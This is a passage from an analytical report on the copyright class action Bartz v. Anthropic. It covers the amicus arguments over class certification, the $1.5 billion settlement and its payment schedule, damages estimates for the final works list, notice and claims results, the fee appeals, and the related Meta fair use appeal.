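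These groups argued that Alsup had certified the class without finding out what kinds of books it covered, who had written them or what licenses applied. Libraries knew from their own digitization projects how hard it can be to work out who owns a book's copyright. Authors Alliance wrote that years of varied publishing contracts had made the problem worse, and that Congress and the Copyright Office had both struggled with it. The closest precedent was the Google Books litigation, which involved some 20 million books and lasted over ten years, with several failed attempts at a class-wide settlement.

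The groups also doubted that three writers could represent the rest of the class. Some authors support fair use and want AI developers to use their books, and the founders of Authors Alliance had opposed certification in the Google case for similar reasons. Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, so the remaining conflict was over the downloads. An author who welcomed AI training could still object to piracy, but one who thought the downloads were also fair use would have been represented in court by people arguing the opposite.

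The Authors Guild (2025), which has more than 16,000 members, answered on August 21 with International Thriller Writers, Romance Writers of America and the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association. No other group seems to have filed on the authors' side. The Guild said Authors Alliance spoke for a small group of academics who do not earn their living from their books. It cited a survey of 850 academic authors in which only 3 percent supported unregulated use of their work for AI training, and another 3 percent supported unpaid use without consent if they were credited. This is good evidence that the dissenters were few, even among academics. The Guild added that dissenters could opt out of the class.

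On ownership, the Guild argued that most of the pirated files were ebooks, a format of the last two decades, so their publishers would be easy to find and would have the authors' contact details. But a recent ebook may be an edition of an old novel whose contract says nothing about electronic rights, so its ownership may still be unclear. Still, the registration and identifier requirements would remove many of the most obscure titles, and the Guild was right that this made the class easier to handle than Google's collection of scanned library books.

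The Guild also said that standard publishing contracts make clear who owns the right to copy a book and how to deal with infringement. The six books in the class order support this, since a publisher held exclusive publishing rights to each one under a contract that also dealt with infringement suits. The film options and translation deals that complicated the paperwork did not change who held the right at issue. But six books by commercially published authors are a small sample, and they are weak evidence about textbooks or anthologies. For anthologies, the Guild asserted that a single owner, usually the publisher, would almost always hold the right to copy the whole book.

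The Guild cited joint work against piracy as evidence that authors and publishers cooperate. It had joined Amazon Publishing and Penguin Random House in suing the pirate site Kiss Library, and they won $7.8 million in 2021. It had also helped federal prosecutors pursue Z-Library. These cases show that authors and publishers will join forces against a pirate, but not how easily they would divide billions of dollars afterwards. Alsup had predicted that disputes over that division would be rare.

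The Guild's case on notice was more concrete because the work had already begun. It had given the authors' lawyers contact details for more than 40,000 authors and estates, and the Authors Registry, a clearinghouse that distributes payments to writers, had supplied details for more than 20,000. Eighteen organizations had agreed to alert their members. The Registry reported finding up to 99 percent of the people it had to pay, but harder searches had lower success rates. In a project with the New York Public Library, the Guild had cleared the rights to 82 percent of the old, out-of-print works. A similar rate would leave many owners unfound in a class this large, but notice does not have to reach every member, and the plan looked workable for most of them.

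The Guild argued that without a class action the courts would face hundreds of thousands of individual suits and would end up consolidating them. That number is doubtful, since many authors would never have sued a large company over a single book. The Guild did not respond to the warnings about settlement pressure and investment.

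## The settlement of August 2025 and what became of the warnings

On August 25, 2025, the authors filed their opposition to Anthropic's emergency motion. The same day, both sides signed a binding term sheet for a class settlement. The Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled on the petition or the emergency motion, and the settlement made those rulings unnecessary.

### How the appeal ended

Alsup had first allowed settlement talks in May 2025. A mediator held several sessions soon afterwards without success, according to class counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). Talks resumed in August under a second mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips. By then Alsup had issued the fair use order and the class order, and the parties had only days left to finish gathering facts.

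On August 26, with the authors' consent, Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to hold the petition and the emergency motion in abeyance, as IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025) reported. This meant setting them aside without deciding them. It was safer for Anthropic than withdrawing the petition, because the 14-day deadline had passed and the company probably could not have filed a new one if the deal had failed.

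The same day, Alsup's *Order re Settlement in Principle* (2025) cancelled the August 28 hearing on Anthropic's request to appeal the fair use order, which left that request undecided too. He gave the parties until noon on September 5 to ask for preliminary approval of the settlement and said he would pause the case if they did. But he kept the December 1 trial date in case the settlement "craters".

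The Ninth Circuit evidently agreed to wait. In March 2026 the authors' lawyers wrote that the emergency motion and Anthropic's request to file a reply were still on hold, and the last event on Law360's page for the appeal, No. 25-4843, is the settlement. On July 20, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over from Alsup, approved the settlement and dismissed the lawsuit with prejudice, which bars the class from bringing the same claims again. The petition then had no practical purpose, however it was formally closed.

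### What Anthropic agreed to

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic required Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, and another $3,000 for each book on the works list beyond 500,000. The final list had 482,460 books, so the payment came to about $3,100 per book before fees and expenses. Anthropic also had to destroy the files from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them.

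In return, the class gave up its claims against Anthropic for having downloaded, scanned and trained on the listed books. Class members kept any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025. Owners of books not on the list kept all their claims.

Anthropic also stated in the agreement that it had not used any part of LibGen or PiLiMi to train a commercially released model. This partly answered Alsup's complaint of August 11 that the company would not say which pirated books it had trained on. The statement also makes the appeal Anthropic had wanted look weaker, because the company had planned to argue that it downloaded the books to develop language models. It could still have pointed to research models and to its copyright filter.

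Anthropic was to pay $300 million after preliminary approval and another $300 million after final approval. Two installments of $450 million were due one and two years after preliminary approval, or sooner if Anthropic raised a large amount of money. The schedule suggests that the $1.5 billion total was a heavy burden for the company in September 2025, when it expected to lose money for the year.

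Alsup put off preliminary approval on September 8, sent the parties 34 questions, and approved the deal on September 25. By September 2, 2026, Anthropic had paid everything except the last $450 million, according to Bartz v. Anthropic class counsel's *Status Report* (2026). The authors' lawyers planned to pay about $2,200 for each claimed work by November 15. The last installment should add a little over $900 per work.

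### The exposure on the final works list

Anthropic had told Alsup that damages could "kill the entire company", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* reported. The briefs supporting its petition had mostly assumed seven million works. The final list makes it possible to redo the calculation:

| Award per work | Basis | Total for 482,460 works | Settlement compared with total |
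| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million | 15.5 times |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million | 4.1 times |
| $23,848 | Average award in past cases | $11.5 billion | 13 percent |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion | 10 percent |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion | 2 percent |

The estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars and more than $1 trillion were therefore far too high. The Foundation for American Innovation's lowest figure, nearly $4 billion, was also about ten times the real minimum. Authors Alliance's estimate of tens of billions was the closest.

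The list may have missed some qualifying books, and several people objected that it had left out theirs. But Anthropic could have added about 17,500 more works at no extra cost, which would have protected it from claims over them, and it added none. Class counsel took this as a sign that the list was nearly complete. That seems right, and a modest number of missing books would not change the table much.

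Even with the corrected count, an award at the ordinary maximum, which required no finding of willful infringement, would have cost Anthropic nearly all of the $15 billion it had ever raised. The maximum for willful infringement exceeded the company's $61.5 billion valuation. A judge could have cut an excessive award after trial, as Alsup noted when he explained his preliminary approval, but Anthropic could not rely on that.

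The price of the settlement doesn't show that Anthropic settled because it feared bankruptcy. A 13 percent chance of an average award, with no liability otherwise, has an expected cost of about $1.5 billion, so a company with no such fear might have paid that much to avoid the trial. A jury might also have awarded much less per book for half a million books than juries in earlier cases had for a few.

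### Why the two sides settled

The approval papers mainly explain why the class should accept the money. In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's petition was "fully briefed" when the parties settled, and treated it as one of the risks of continuing the case. The class's lawyers wrote that they were confident of defeating the petition but could not rule out losing class certification before trial. They were defending their own settlement, so they had a reason to stress the risks.

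Alsup was less worried. In his *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he saw "almost no risk" that the main issues would undo certification. He saw some risk from ownership disputes but thought they would probably not be enough to undo it.

The Ninth Circuit's record also suggests a modest risk. Multiplying Klonoff's rates for petitions granted and class rulings reversed gives about a 12 percent chance that a petition would overturn a class ruling. Defendants' petitions tended to do worse than average and petitions with outside support tended to do better, so Anthropic's chance could have been higher or lower.

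The trial was probably a bigger risk for the authors. If Anthropic had proved fair use, the class would have received nothing. If it had shown that it reasonably believed its use was fair, the jury could have awarded as little as $200 per work. Even a large verdict would have meant years of appeals.

The plaintiffs may also have felt pressure to settle. A commentator quoted in Daily Journal's *Anthropic reaches settlement in landmark copyright class action* thought the work of compiling the lists had pushed them to do so. The works list was due a week after the parties signed the term sheet, and the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts put thousands of hours into it.

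Anthropic warned in its petition that the class order put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle, and the timing fits that warning. Mediation failed before the class order and succeeded less than six weeks after it. But between the failed mediation and the successful one, Alsup also refused to excuse the pirated copies. Randy McCarthy, a lawyer at Hall Estill, told IPWatchdog that a settlement became likely once the case centered on those copies, because liability for them was "fairly straightforward". On his account, Anthropic settled because its case was weak. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

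The payment was clearly so large because of the class order. Without a class, the owners of the six books whose rights Alsup traced could have recovered at most $900,000. But a class action is supposed to raise the stakes by combining claims, and the death knell argument requires pressure to settle regardless of the merits. Anthropic's case is a poor test of that argument because Alsup had already rejected the company's main defense on the existing record, and its employees had written damaging messages about the pirate sites.

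TechNet's group made the narrower prediction that class orders tend to escape appellate review because the parties settle first, as happened here. Anthropic had filed its petition on time, found five groups of supporters and received a full response, but the case settled before the Ninth Circuit decided whether to hear an appeal.

### Notice, ownership and dissenting authors

Anthropic had warned that the court might have to notify up to seven million people, but the settlement administrator sent direct notices to 594,945 potential class members. For 99.5 percent of the listed works, at least one notice did not come back as undeliverable. This is much better than the Authors Guild's 82 percent success rate with old, out-of-print books would have suggested, and it shows that the registration and identifier requirements made the owners easier to find.

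Rightsholders eventually claimed 449,731 works, or 93 percent of the list. That is strong evidence that most owners could come forward and identify their books, but it does not show that they agreed on how to divide the money. The claim form offered a default even split between author and publisher for most books, but no default for textbooks and similar works, because contracts varied and the lawyers found no agreed norm. Authors Alliance had warned about this kind of variety.

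A special master, a court-appointed outside lawyer, decides the disputes that claimants cannot resolve. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, claimants had 60 days instead of 30 to gather documents and try to reach agreement, and some disputes could take longer. The share of works in dispute would be the best test of Alsup's prediction that such conflicts would be very rare, but the September status report did not include it. The settlement was also an easier test of his prediction than a trial would have been, because Anthropic had no reason to challenge anyone's ownership once it had agreed to a fixed payment.

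Authors Alliance had doubted that the named authors could represent writers who support AI training. Only 350 valid requests to leave the class arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. Many objectors to the settlement wanted more money, but none challenged the named authors' adequacy as representatives. The few requests to leave and the lack of such challenges suggest that few authors felt strongly enough to resist, though a writer who thought the downloads were fair use had little reason to turn down $3,000.

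NetChoice had feared that people who use AI tools would be harmed. One objector asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that such requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had to destroy pirated files but did not have to withdraw Claude.

### Other class actions and investment

NetChoice had also warned that Alsup's order would become a template. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI*, published on October 8, 2025, showed that there were many other cases in which courts could imitate it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* called the deal one of the first in dozens of such cases and a possible benchmark for the rest.

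The best test of the prediction is whether other judges certify classes because Alsup did. More lawsuits or settlements would not confirm it by themselves. According to eWeek's *Anthropic and Authors Settle Landmark AI Copyright Case*, Anthropic told the Ninth Circuit in its petition that proposed class actions over books were already pending against other AI companies. Alsup's order was the first to certify a class in a copyright case against an AI company, but it does not bind other judges. It also relied on a catalog, hashes and the fact that Anthropic had downloaded whole libraries in bulk. Lawyers could reuse that reasoning against a company that had taken the same libraries, but it would help them much less in a case about images or text gathered piecemeal from the open web.

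Parties to other disputes will probably use the $3,000 figure more readily than the legal reasoning. Other companies accused of downloading pirated books, and the people suing them, now know what one defendant paid per work. Under the fair use order's reasoning, the figure means little for a company that bought its books.

TechNet's group had predicted that investors would avoid AI companies exposed to such large claims, but they did not avoid Anthropic. By March 2026 the company had completed a financing of at least $5 billion, large enough to bring forward the first $450 million installment. It went public on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The $1.5 billion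 settlement equaled less than 2 percent of that offering. The settlement agreement brings the last $450 million forward if a public offering raises at least $10 billion for Anthropic, so that payment should fall due within 30 days of the closing instead of in September 2027.

This success is weak evidence against the warning. The class order threatened Anthropic with an unlimited verdict for only 39 days before the parties signed the term sheet, and later investors knew what the claims would cost. They might have behaved differently with a trial still ahead. Anthropic was also an unusually attractive investment, and it could pay a sum that would have bankrupted a small startup. One company's fundraising also cannot show how much investors would have put into it or its competitors without the lawsuit. A proper test would compare companies that faced similar claims with companies that did not,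 before and after July 2025.

### Whether the questions reached the Ninth Circuit later

The settlement did not bring the class order or the fair use order back to the Ninth Circuit. Class counsel reported that no class member or objector appealed on time. One objector, Stacy Werner, mailed a request to appeal on August 25, 2026, after the deadline, and class counsel asked the court to deny it.

Two groups of law firms did appeal, but only over fees. The authors' lead lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, and Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million. She gave nothing to firms that the court had not appointed to represent the class. Two of these firms, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, had worked with publishers and filed one notice of appeal. Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, which had worked with authors, filed the other. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement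 With Anthropic* (2026) confirms that they challenge only the fee part of the judgment. Under the settlement agreement, such appeals do not delay payments to the class. The Ninth Circuit also has no reason to decide in these appeals whether Alsup should have certified the class.

The fair use questions have a better chance of reaching the Ninth Circuit through the case against Meta. Thirteen authors have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his ruling that training on their books was fair, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Much like Anthropic in July 2025, they argue that judges have already disagreed on a novel question, but they want the opposite result. If Chhabria consents, the Ninth Circuit must still agree to take the case.

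Such an appeal could settle whether courts should judge downloading separately from the training it served, a question Anthropic had raised and on which Chhabria and Alsup had differed. It would not need to decide whether the owners of half a million books can sue together, because Chhabria's ruling did not involve a certified class.
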